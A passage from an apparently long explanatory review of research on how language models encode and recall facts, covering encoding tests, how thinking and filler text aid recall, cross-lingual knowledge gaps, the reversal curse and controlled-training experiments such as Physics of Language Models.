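That seems likely, though the options may help. In the reverse question about Bobby Paterson, the choices are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. Friends Again can't be right, because it appears in the question as the former band of Paterson's partners. Some reverse questions also needed an extra detail to have a single answer. A question about which film premiered at a festival in Rome, for example, has to name the director, so someone who knows the director's work could pick the film from a list without knowing about the premiere. Options that all fit these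 details would better test whether the model recognises the connection itself.

None of 104 statistical tests showed a significant difference between how often a model passed the formal wording of a question and how often it passed the casual one. This shows that neither wording is harder overall, but not that a model gives the same answer to both. If a model failed the formal wording for 20 facts and the casual wording for 20 others, the tests would show no difference. The researchers also tried only two wordings in each direction.

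### Whether the passage gives the answer away

The encoding tests show the model a passage, so it might guess the answer instead of remembering it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had instructions to drop facts that were easy to guess, such as the country of an airline based in Johannesburg. But some of the good examples in those instructions are guessable too. One passage describes a Canadian from Edmonton, nicknamed "Miracle Baby", who survived two hours without a heartbeat, and leaves out the cause. Someone who had never heard of her might well guess hypothermia.

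Gemma 3 1B passed an encoding test for only about 14% of the facts, so not every model can work out the answers from the passages alone. A stronger model is better at guessing, though. Running the same tests on articles about events after a model's training would show how often it passes without having stored the facts.

Guessing from the passage can't explain most of the disputed facts. GPT-5 encoded but did not directly recall 34% of the facts, and thinking recovered nearly two-thirds of those. A fact counted as recovered only if GPT-5 passed all four questions about it, none of which came with the passage. For the remaining facts, about 12% of the total, which GPT-5 couldn't recall even with thinking, passing the encoding test is the main evidence that the model holds them at all, and some may really be encoding failures.

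A smaller hint makes guessing easier to measure. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) made 16 open models begin their answers with the first word, or fragment of a word, of the right answer. When the answer was longer than the hint, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on English trivia and search questions. Hearing the first sound of a word can likewise help a person recall it. But a hint can also help someone guess an answer they don't know, as when a person told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" guesses Paris.

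Sok and colleagues looked at questions where the beginning of the correct answer was not among the model's likely choices. They paired questions with the same type of answer and tested each question with the beginning of its correct answer and with the beginning of its partner's. They chose pairs in which the model had rated the two beginnings about equally likely. If the correct beginning only helped the model guess, the model should have continued both with equal confidence. Four models continued the correct beginning more confidently in 60 to 67% of cases, where chance would give 50%.

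This is clear evidence of some stored knowledge, but not of much. Corrected for guessing in the same way as the models' verdicts on basketball scores, the results suggest that the models recognised the right beginning in only 20 to 33% of cases. However, these were the hardest cases. For about two-fifths of the errors of two Llama models, the right beginning was already among the model's likely choices, and the hint only had to make the model favour it over the others.

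### Training can hide facts and bring them out

The encoding tests may also miss facts that a network has stored. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, compared the same models before and after post-training. They had each version complete sentences such as "The total area of Vygozero is", sampled 8 to 12 answers and took the most common one. Gemma 3 27B got 88 of 100 areas right to within 5% before post-training. The post-trained version got 59 right when asked in a chat and 58 when given the same unfinished sentences.

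The form of the question therefore explains almost none of the loss. A dozen answers are too few to establish that the post-trained model forgot facts, as Khalil and Mourad say it did. The right area appeared at least once for 69% of the places, down from 95% before post-training, and it might have appeared for more of them with more samples. Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Nemo lost only 8 points, so post-training doesn't have to cause such a large loss. Calderon and colleagues tested post-trained models, so the model before post-training may have been able to complete some of the 23% of facts that Gemma 3 27B failed to encode.

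Later training can have a similar effect. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that training a model further on a specialised field cut its score on open trivia questions from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice exams stayed level or rose slightly. This fits a loss of recall better than a loss of stored facts. However, the exams and the trivia questions cover different facts, so the comparison can't show which was lost.

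Training can also improve recall without teaching the facts. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for answering factual questions correctly without reasoning first. They removed any test question that asked for a fact covered in the training questions. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, still rose from 30% to 46%. Across three models and three sets of questions, accuracy rose on average by about 27% of its original level.

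Before this training, the researchers had drawn 128 answers from the model to each test question. On questions where the model's most probable answer had been wrong, the trained model answered correctly about 52% of the time if the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times among the 128, but only 6 to 13% of the time if it had never appeared. With 256 attempts, the untrained model could usually produce the facts that the trained model gave on its first attempt. The training seems mostly to have made the model more likely to give answers it already gave occasionally.

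Some of the gain may come from learning which kind of answer is marked correct in a given set of questions, since a search query often has several defensible answers. Llama's accuracy rose less on trivia questions, from 64 to 70%, and did not rise on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult factual questions. But Yang and colleagues found that training on one set usually improved accuracy on the others, which is hard to explain if the model learned only what kind of answer one set requires.

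### Why thinking helps with a simple fact

Thinking before answering can help a model recall a fact, such as a bassist's name, even though there are no steps to work through as there are in arithmetic. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, report that GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, answered 45% of trivia questions correctly without thinking and 60% with it. A smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained only about one percentage point.

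In WikiProfile, models trained to think recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but did not recall directly, and only 5 to 15% of the facts they had not encoded. The second percentage is not very precise for Gemini 3 Pro, which had only about 40 unencoded facts. Still, the results suggest that thinking mostly retrieves stored facts and seldom works out missing ones.

Calderon and colleagues found that in most models trained to think, thinking increased both the number of questions with at least one right answer out of eight and the number answered right nearly every time. More varied answers can't explain the second increase. Variety would make it more likely that one of the eight answers is right by luck, but fewer questions would be answered right nearly every time. That pattern did appear in the Gemma 3 models, which had no special training in thinking and were only prompted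 to reason step by step.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the cause in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can run with thinking on or off. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected selection from SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. In one experiment they replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and then had the model answer.

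| Before answering | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

Meaningless text produced most of the improvement on a single attempt, probably because it gives the model more computation before it answers. A network passes each word through a fixed number of layers, which may not be enough to find a fact. Each additional word adds another pass through the layers, and later passes can use the hidden states from earlier ones.

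To check whether thinking mode alone improves answers, whatever the thinking contains, Gekhman and colleagues also tried the sentence "Let me think." only once, with thinking still on. The model did better when the sentence was repeated, so length itself matters. For example, without thinking the model said that Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2019. It gave the correct year, 2018, after its own thinking, which only restated the question and planned a web search, and also after the repeated sentence. After a single "Let me think." it was wrong again.

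On SimpleQA-Verified, adding filler improved results up to about 2,000 tokens (words or word fragments), after which they declined. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) also found that gains level off and then reverse when the filler is very long. Earlier commercial models got no benefit from filler, but the paper cites experiments in which 300 words of counting nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that link three facts, from 18% to 34%. Models seem to have learned to use filler without any training aimed at it.

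### Facts that lead to other facts

Gekhman and colleagues gave the model up to 100 attempts at each question and weighted the results for many attempts more heavily. On this measure, filler of any length did worse than real thinking. They suspected that the facts a model mentions while thinking make the answer easier to find, much as thinking of one thing reminds a person of another, and they call this factual priming.

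To test this, they extracted the facts from the model's thinking and removed any statement that gave the answer. They then gave the model the remaining short list of facts, with thinking turned off. The list recovered most of the benefit of thinking over many attempts, and it did considerably better than filler of about the same length.

The researchers asked a model for the tenth king of Nepal. It wrongly answered Jitari Malla when it didn't think first. When it did, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. It still answered Birendra when the researchers gave it the list without his name. When they replaced the list with filler, it named the seventh king.

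In this example the facts helped, but not necessarily by reminding the model of the answer. A list of the first nine kings also helps the model keep count, just as someone might recite the alphabet to find the letter after Q. Throughout the experiment, the researchers removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so the right name could still appear elsewhere in the list. Picking a plausible name from a list is easier than recalling it. Removing every mention of the answer would show how much of the effect remains, but it would also delete some facts that a model would naturally recall.

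Training a model to recall facts doesn't obviously make its thinking richer. Ma and Hewitt rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for answering trivia questions correctly, which raised its accuracy when thinking from 60% to 70%. Its thinking grew only slightly longer, from an average of 94 tokens to 107. In many cases where training helped, the model just stated the right answer sooner. On SimpleQA, accuracy went from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be due to chance.

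### When thinking starts from a false fact

Inventing facts while thinking may make a model less likely to answer correctly. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash think about each question 100 times, then had the same model use web search to check each fact from its thinking separately. On SimpleQA-Verified, the answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

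Much of this difference could come from the questions. A model that knows little about a subject will tend to both invent facts about it and get the answer wrong. The researchers therefore compared attempts at the same question, using questions with at least ten attempts containing false facts and ten containing true ones. For each question, they plotted the share of right answers after false facts against the share after true ones. If false facts had no effect, the points should lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86.

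This evidence is weaker than it looks. With only ten attempts, a model that gets a question right half the time will often score 40% or 60%, and such random errors in the horizontal measure flatten a fitted line even if false facts do no harm. Averaging the difference between the two shares across questions would be safer. Even a real difference wouldn't prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer, because on some attempts the model may, for instance, confuse two people with similar names and make both errors as a result. Inserting a false fact into otherwise identical thinking would test the cause directly.

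Gekhman and colleagues also calculated how accurate the model would be if it answered only after reasoning that stated facts, all of them true. Accuracy would rise from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This filter is of little use while the model is answering, because a system that can check each fact on the web could usually look up the answer too. It could be more useful in training, by letting a developer reward a model for recalling true facts before it answers.

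## Asking the same question in different languages

Translating a question changes its words but not its answer. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash when Kreeda Bharti was established, a fact they took from a Wikipedia article that exists only in Hindi. The model correctly answered 1992 in Hindi but often got the year wrong in Hebrew.

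A model that reliably answers a question correctly in Hindi must encode the fact, so missing knowledge can't explain its errors in Hebrew. It may misunderstand the Hebrew question, or understand it and still fail to recall the fact. A bad translation can also make the comparison invalid. When Piratla and colleagues checked some persistent errors, they found that the Chinese version of a question about the Rock Basement festival called it "Rock Cellar".

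### Gaps in current models

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly from exams, in 91 languages. GPT-5.5 translated them into English and sorted them by how closely the answer is tied to a place. General questions, such as those about mathematics or physics, have the same answer everywhere. Local questions are about things like folk practices and regional dishes, which English-language sources rarely cover. The table gives the percentage of each kind that a model got right.

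| Model | General, original language | General, English | Local, original language | Local, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 63.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.9 | 72.1 | 57.0 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 64.3 | 71.6 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.7 | 66.8 | 45.3 | 45.6 |

On general questions, Gemini scores 5.6 points higher in the original languages than in English translation. This suggests that translation damaged some of the questions, since Gemini is unlikely to be better at physics in 91 languages than in English. On local questions the lead is 11.9 points, so 6.3 points seem specific to local facts. The same subtraction gives between 5 and 10 points for every model in the table. Even Qwen and Llama, which do worse in the original language overall, lose much less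 on local questions. Local facts therefore seem easier to recall in the language of the place, though translation may account for some of this advantage, because it probably damages the name of a dish more than an equation.

Romanou and colleagues also counted the questions that a model got right only in English. In most open models, this happened slightly more often with regional questions than with general ones, but lucky guesses inflate the count where accuracy is low. For 13.6% of regional questions, 23 models as a group did no better than chance in either language, so most of the models probably lack those facts.

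Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, gave 30 open models 3,300 quiz questions in English, French, Italian, Spanish, German and Dutch. For 52% of the questions, on average, a model was right in some languages and wrong in others. Guessing alone could produce this much inconsistency. A model that knew 30% of the answers in every language and picked at random from the four options for the rest would have about the same accuracy as the tested models, which averaged about 48%, and would get mixed results on 57% of the questions.

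Differences in average accuracy between languages are better evidence. Minerva-7B, which its developers trained on Italian and English, got 44 to 45% of the questions right in those languages and 34 to 38% in the other four. But Minerva may read German badly, so we can't tell from its results whether it failed to recall the answers or to understand the questions.

### Understanding without recall

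da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, removed the need to recall anything. Five models read articles and answered questions about them. The questions and answers stayed in English, and only the language of the article changed. The articles came from the Jehovah's Witnesses, whose translators cover languages that few other publishers do. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer.

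On questions that required some inference, the models averaged 0.456 when the article was in English. When the article was in one of 16 other languages, from Icelandic to Fon, they averaged 0.078 lower (about 17%). The drop tended to be larger for languages with less digital text.

Much of the loss may come from the scoring. These models should read Portuguese well, but they scored 0.061 lower with Portuguese articles than with English ones, and the 16 other languages averaged only 0.016 below Portuguese. A model that reads the English article can copy phrases that appear in the reference answer, while a model that reads the Portuguese one has to translate and may choose different words. The largest losses were on questions asking for literal details or reorganised information, as expected under this explanation.

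Some of the loss is real, though. People who compared pairs of answers without knowing the article's language preferred the answer from the better-resourced language in 61.6% of 138 clear decisions. The study can't show how often a model misreads a short factual question in Fon, because all its questions were in English.

### Facts that stay in one language

Three groups of researchers trained their own models, controlling which facts appeared in which language in the training data, to find out why models fail to transfer facts between languages.

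In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks of about two million parameters on the birth and death dates and places of invented people. The facts were written in two artificial languages, each with its own sentence patterns and words, though names, cities and years looked the same in both. Some facts appeared in both languages and the rest in only one. The networks recalled more than 99% of the facts in the language they had learned them in, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40 to 100%.

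The networks that did well had formed similar hidden states for the same fact in both languages early in training. Blum and colleagues measured this with a score, averaged over many facts:

unification score = similarity of a fact's hidden states between languages / their similarity within one language

If sentences about a fact have a similarity of 0.8 within the same language and 0.4 across different languages, the score is 0.5. The correlation between this score and accuracy in the other language was above 0.95.

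Two features of the training text made it harder for models to recall in one language what they had learned in another. The first was how well the language predicted the answer, as when Spanish text mentions Madrid more often than German text does. When the researchers added new facts so that each city and year appeared equally often in both languages, recall across languages improved, even when no fact appeared in both. The second was how easy the language was to recognise. In networks that read letter by letter, recall across languages was worse when one language was in capitals and the other in lower case.

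Real languages differ in many ways at once, so Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models on two copies of English. Software converts each token into a number before the network receives it, and the two copies used different numbers for the same tokens. The researchers added 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then estimated how much each appearance helped the model pick the right answer in language A:

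accuracy in A = constant + a × (appearances in A) + b × (appearances in B)

transfer score = 100 × b / a

If 100 appearances in English raise accuracy on English questions by ten points, and 100 appearances in Arabic raise accuracy on the same questions by one point, the transfer score from Arabic to English is 10%. The table averages the scores for the two directions.

| Languages | 360 million parameters | 7 billion parameters |
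|---|---|---|
| English and its copy | −2.6% | −1.5% |
| English and Arabic | 0.9% | 5.9% |
| English and Russian | 1.9% | not tested |
| English and Arabic written with English words | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| English and Russian written with English words | 23.3% | not tested |

The small negative scores mean that no facts transferred. Different token numbers were therefore enough to keep facts completely separate, even when grammar and meaning were identical. The last two rows show the results when each Arabic or Russian word was replaced with an English equivalent in the original word order. This improved transfer considerably, but only when the meanings matched. With a shuffled Arabic dictionary, the score fell to 3.0%.

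These experiments may exaggerate the separation in commercial models. Gaber and colleagues made sure that no Arabic document in the training text was a translation of an English one, whereas the web is full of translations and pages that mix languages. Their models also had no post-training and produced no reasoning before answering. Even with English words throughout, the Arabic score was far below 100%, so different tokens can't be the only cause.

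In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text with selected sentences removed. They then tested 500 real facts, each with four tempting wrong answers.

| Persian text used in training | Right in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| All of it | 46.6% |
| All except sentences naming both the subject and the answer | 40.0% |
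| All except sentences naming the subject | 32.4% |
| All except a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% |

The full Persian text raised accuracy by about 21 points. Persian text without any mention of the subjects raised it by only about 6 points, although the model got over half of these facts right in English. Transfer from English to Persian depended heavily on how often the subject appeared in the English text. Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions hardly transferred. For subjects with one to ten million mentions, the model gave the right Persian answer to 51% of the facts it got right in English, compared with 82% when it had trained on the full Persian text.

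Removing every sentence about Einstein also removes the Persian spelling of his name. The model might be able to use facts about him to answer in Persian, but not recognise who the question is about. When Oji and colleagues put the names back in neutral sentences, accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. But those repetitive sentences contained little to help the model connect the Persian name with the English one, so it may still be failing to recognise the name.

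### Answers that scatter around the right one

Piratla and colleagues argue that facts mostly do cross between languages, and that models are just less sure of them in the new language. Their argument depends on the difference between bias and variance. Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter. These invented answers to the Kreeda Bharti question show the difference:

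| Ten answers | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1979, 1984, 1988, 1990, 1992, 1992, 1994, 1997, 2001, 2003 | 1992 | 7 years |
| 1941, 1944, 1947, 1949, 1950, 1950, 1951, 1953, 1956, 1959 | 1950 | 5 years |

average squared error = (average answer − right answer)² + spread²

In the top row, the bias is zero and the error of about 48 is all variance. The model is right in only two of ten attempts, but it seems to have the fact and lack confidence in it. In the bottom row, bias accounts for 1,764 of the error of about 1,789. Repeating the question more times would not bring those answers closer to 1992, which suggests a barrier between the languages.

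Most answers aren't numbers, so the researchers also describe low confidence in terms of odds:

odds of the right answer over a wrong one in the new language = (the same odds in the original language)^γ

Here γ is between 0 and 1, and a lower value means less confidence. Suppose there are ten equally likely wrong answers and γ is 0.5. If the right answer had a probability of 99% in Hindi, it would have a probability of 76% in Hebrew. Similarly, 90% would become 49%, and 60% would become 28%. The right answer would still be the most likely one in each case, so a vote over enough attempts would select it. A barrier would make a wrong answer the most likely, so a vote would select that answer instead.

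Piratla and colleagues drew ten answers to each question in each language. Many of the questions came from ECLeKTic, a test built from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one of 12 languages. The more answers they averaged, the closer the results in the original language and the other languages became. They estimate that the errors are unbiased for about 90% of these questions, and for about 95% of a set of exam questions with answer options in mixed languages.

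The 90% figure is a share of all the questions, not of the gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 59.9% of the ECLeKTic questions right in the original language and 49.0% in the others, a gap of 11 points. If a barrier affects one question in ten, those questions could account for most of that gap. The estimate also averages answers across eleven languages, so errors in different directions could cancel out.

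The questions that ask for a year provide more convincing evidence. With ten answers combined, the difference in accuracy between the original language and the others was no longer statistically significant for three of four models. But there were only about 80 such questions before translation, too few to rule out a gap of several points. When a model gave nearly the same answer every time in the original language, it almost always gave that answer in the other languages too, which a complete barrier between languages would have prevented.

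An average close to the right year can also come from a good guess. Piratla and colleagues expect a model that doesn't recognise Kreeda Bharti to guess any year from 1500 BC to 2024. But such a model might choose a recent date because the organisation's purpose sounds modern, and so land near 1992.

When a model's answers vary, its most consistent answer isn't necessarily right either. In one test, Gemini's answers to this question averaged 1991.7, with a spread of 8.4 years. When it always chose the most probable next word, it answered 1986 every time.

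### Whether both accounts can be true

Both accounts can be true, even of the same fact. The training experiments measure how much a model learns in one language from text in another, while Piratla and colleagues measure the answers of finished models. A weak connection between languages could produce both results. At the 5.9% rate that Gaber and colleagues measured for their larger English–Arabic model, a fact that appeared 1,000 times in one language would be learned in the other as if it had appeared there 59 times. That might be enough to make the right answer the most likely one without making the model confident in it.

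The evidence on names also makes the accounts easier to reconcile. Piratla and colleagues closed 60 to 70% of the gap for Gemini 2.0 models by keeping names in their original spelling inside translated questions. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be recognising who or what the question is about, as the Persian experiment also suggests. But unfamiliar spelling isn't always an obstacle. Models correctly answered a question about the Indian site of Pavagadh in almost every language, although the researchers found its name on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean.

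The kind of fact probably matters too. In one of Blum and colleagues' networks, years transferred perfectly between languages, but cities did not. Much of the best evidence for scattered answers comes from years, so it may not extend to facts whose answer is a name. Years also tend to be written the same way in different scripts, while names of people and cities often aren't.

Model size may explain part of the disagreement, since the experiments that found strong separation used much smaller models than Gemini or GPT-5. But Romanou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that larger open models have a smaller gap between English and other languages, even though they are more accurate overall. A direct test would be to add invented facts to a large model's training text in one language, then ask about each fact many times in another. The answers would centre on the right one if the fact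 had transferred weakly, and on something else if it had not transferred at all.

### What averaging and training recover

Averaging is of limited practical use because a user wants one answer and most answers aren't numbers. So Piratla and colleagues also tried putting a question and five translations of it into one prompt. They left out translations in the script of the original language so that the prompt couldn't contain the original question. The table shows the percentage of ECLeKTic questions answered correctly.

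| Model | Original language, one version | Other languages, one version | Original language, with translations | Other languages, with translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9 | 49.0 | 57.6 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7 | 58.9 | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| GPT-5 | 64.6 | 58.6 | 65.9 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.1 | 36.3 | 39.8 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3 | 30.9 | 51.4 | 42.9 |

The gap shrank by more than a third in every model. Piratla and colleagues take this as support for their account, but several translations also give the model several spellings of a name, and one familiar spelling might be enough to get past a barrier. The method relies on good translations, which users rarely have, and it often made results worse when both languages had relatively little text online. On questions that moved between Hebrew and Indonesian, the share that GPT-5 got right in both languages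 fell from 46.6% to 31.0%.

von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, tried to fix the inconsistency through training. They wrote multiple-choice questions about 58,807 facts in 12 languages and trained two models of 7 billion parameters, the mainly English OLMo 2 and the more multilingual Qwen 2.5. Ordinary training showed the models the right answers. Another method, DCO, trained them to give the same answer similar probabilities in every language. CM-Align used a model's own English answers as the guide for the other languages. Finally, a version of GRPO, a method that rewards good answers, had the model answer each question in all 12 languages, with a point for each right answer and a bonus if all were right.

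The table shows the percentage of facts that a model got right in all 12 languages on multiple-choice questions. It also shows accuracy on a separate test without answer options, in ten languages that the training didn't include.

| Training | OLMo, right in all 12 | Qwen, right in all 12 | OLMo, no options, new languages | Qwen, no options, new languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 5.3 | 13.3 | 35.8 |
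| Right answers | 1.8 | 8.7 | 13.0 | 39.9 |
| DCO | 6.4 | 11.8 | 17.3 | 35.9 |
| CM-Align | 4.3 | 6.9 | 22.2 | 39.0 |
| GRPO | 1.9 | 7.7 | 19.2 | 44.0 |

Even the best result, 11.8%, leaves most of the inconsistency in place, although getting all 12 right is a harsh standard for models that get only about half of single questions right. DCO improved agreement between languages the most, but it barely helped Qwen when there were no options to choose from.

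GRPO raised Qwen's scores in new languages by about 8 points, which is the best sign of recovered knowledge. The test excluded questions that overlapped with the training facts, so the training can't have supplied the answers directly. It more likely made it easier for Qwen to recall facts it already encoded, though some of the gain may come from learning to give short answers in the right language.

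By contrast, when von Rad and colleagues trained the original Qwen on 235 million tokens of text paired with its translations, mostly from TED talks, the model's accuracy on the test without options fell by 12 points in the new languages.

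## Training models on controlled facts to see what they can later use

Outsiders don't know how often a commercial model's training text mentioned Oasis's first gig, or in what words. The model may get a question about the gig wrong because the text never stated the fact in that order, or right because the text contained that very question. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by training a model on invented facts, as some did to study transfer between languages. They then know every training sentence that stated a fact, and can change one feature of those sentences at a time.

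### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, director of the fictional "A Journey Through Time". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about these people, which means they trained the existing model further on a small amount of new text. The sentences always gave the name before the description for 30 celebrities, and after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A third group of 30 appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts can be reversed.

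The researchers then asked about the first two groups in new wordings. These are the results for the largest GPT-3 model:

| Order in training | Right when asked in the same order | Right when asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% is low partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description word for word. The zeros are harder to dismiss. A model might fail to name Daphne Barrington but still give her name a slightly higher probability, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training text. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs, and in 11 the right name was, on average, slightly less likely.

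The models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt. Every size of GPT-3 got more than 96% of the reversals right when the prompt contained the fact and three worked examples.

The fine-tuned model encodes the fact by Calderon and colleagues' definition, because it can reproduce it in the original order. But it seems to have stored the fact only in the direction from name to description, much like the phone book sorted by name. Berglund and colleagues suggest this is because, when training raises the probability of the description after the name, it may change the hidden states for the name so that they carry information about the description. Nothing in that step trains the network to produce the name from the description.

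The same paper's best-known example involves real people. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Tom Cruise when asked who her son was. It named celebrities' parents 79% of the time. It was then asked about only the parents it had named, and it identified their celebrity children 33% of the time. Because these pairs were chosen for GPT-4's success in the first direction, the 33% is not directly comparable with the 79%, and comparing it with the 100% accuracy on the same pairs makes the reverse direction look worse. The web also has much more text about Tom Cruise than about his mother, so this test shows an uneven result without isolating its cause.

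Later work traced part of the problem to next-word prediction. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on reversed questions for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, and 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text both forwards and backwards, with names left intact, which greatly improved their answers to reversed questions. They argue that adding more web text won't remove the problem, because most subjects get few mentions and some facts will appear in only one order. Strong models now score only a few points lower on reversed questions about Wikipedia facts if they think first, but GPT-3's near-total failure shows what can happen when nothing else in the training text helps a model find the answer.

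### Memorised but out of reach

A reversed question tests recall in a direction the model was not trained on, but Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found in part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models* that a model can fail even in the original direction. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, spent her early years in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. The details always came in the same order, and the name appeared only at the start.

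They trained a small network from scratch on only these biographies, for 540 passes. It then correctly predicted the first word or fragment of each detail more than 99% of the time. They fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people and tested it on the other half.

| What the network read about each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five different wordings, details in the same order | 41% |
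| One wording, in five different orders | 70% |
| Five different wordings, each in a shuffled order | 96.6% |

More than half of the 9.7% came from dates of birth, which always followed the name directly. A network over five times as large also failed after 1,350 training passes when the data included only one biography of each person.

This is probably because a fixed order lets the network predict "Meta" from everything before it, including the date of birth and MIT. It never has to connect the company with the name, which is all that a question provides. Allen-Zhu and Li checked this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from the hidden states. After training on the fixed order, when the network had read only the name, the probe identified the employer about as often as chance. After training on five shuffled biographies per person, it did so almost every time.

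This is the clearest case of an encoded fact that a model can't recall, because the researchers know that the text contained it and that the network could reproduce it. It also suggests that better post-training may not always fix poor recall. Practice questions about 50,000 people did not help, because the network had associated the facts with the wrong cue before the practice began. Mixing the same kind of questions into training from the start raised accuracy to 86.6%, even with one biography per person.

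Web text rarely presents a fact only in one paragraph repeated hundreds of times, so commercial models should have less of this problem. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that including varied biographies of some people in the training data, as real celebrities have, considerably improved answers about people with only one biography. A model trained on thousands of biographies in many styles may therefore learn to connect details to names in general.

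Training to fill in blanks seemed to help GLM with reversals, but it does not work for every model. BERT, an older kind of model trained that way, could not learn to answer most of these questions even in the original direction.

### Simple operations on a known fact

The companion paper, part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), starts from networks that could state almost everyone's date of birth and field of study. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned them to answer questions that required one more step, such as whether Anya was born in an even-numbered month. Some networks had to answer immediately, while others learned to state the relevant facts first, as in "October. Yes."

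| Question | Chance | Answering at once | Stating the facts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-numbered month? (10,000 people in training) | 50.0% | 75.9% | 94.2% |
| Even-numbered month? (50,000 people) | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Whose birth month is later? (50,000 people) | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Whose field ranks higher? (50,000 people) | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |

The ranking in the last row used an arbitrary "luckiness" score for each of 100 fields. The networks had to work out these scores from the training answers, and they clearly could, since their answers were almost perfect when they named both fields before answering.

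In the first row, the network stated the right month for 91.0% of people. If it judged those correctly and guessed on the rest, its accuracy would be:

0.910 + 0.090 × 0.5 = 95.5%

That is close to the actual 94.2%, so nearly all the remaining errors came from recalling the wrong month rather than from misjudging whether a month was even. The network could recall the month and could judge whether a month was even, but it combined the two steps poorly unless it wrote the month down first. This may be because finding the month uses most of the network's layers and leaves too few for the next step.

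Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models can't efficiently perform even one such step on stored facts without writing it out. Training on 50,000 examples did raise the even-month score to 95.3%, but that is a lot of examples for sorting only 12 months. A model could also give a full date of birth but fail to give the year alone, apparently because the year had always followed the month and day.

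The networks failed almost completely at searching in reverse. Given every detail of Anya's life, they could not produce even her first name, although they had been trained on such questions about half the people. They succeeded only if the biographies put some details before the name. This confirms the reversal result in networks trained from scratch, so fine-tuning can't be its only cause.

GPT-4 showed similar weaknesses. It produced the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. But it could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the verse number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with that number. Asked which of two people was born earlier, without writing out the dates, it was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950 and 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910. Allen-Zhu and Li suspect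 that there was less training text about the narrower group, but its birth dates are also closer together, so a rough idea of someone's era helps less.

They rechecked some of these failures in May 2024 and said the limitation may be inherent in this kind of model. Since then, leading models have come to usually think before they answer, so they write out the month or the verse number without being told to. The weakness within a single step may well remain, and it would matter most when a user or developer turns thinking off to save time or money.

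### The same text in the prompt or in training

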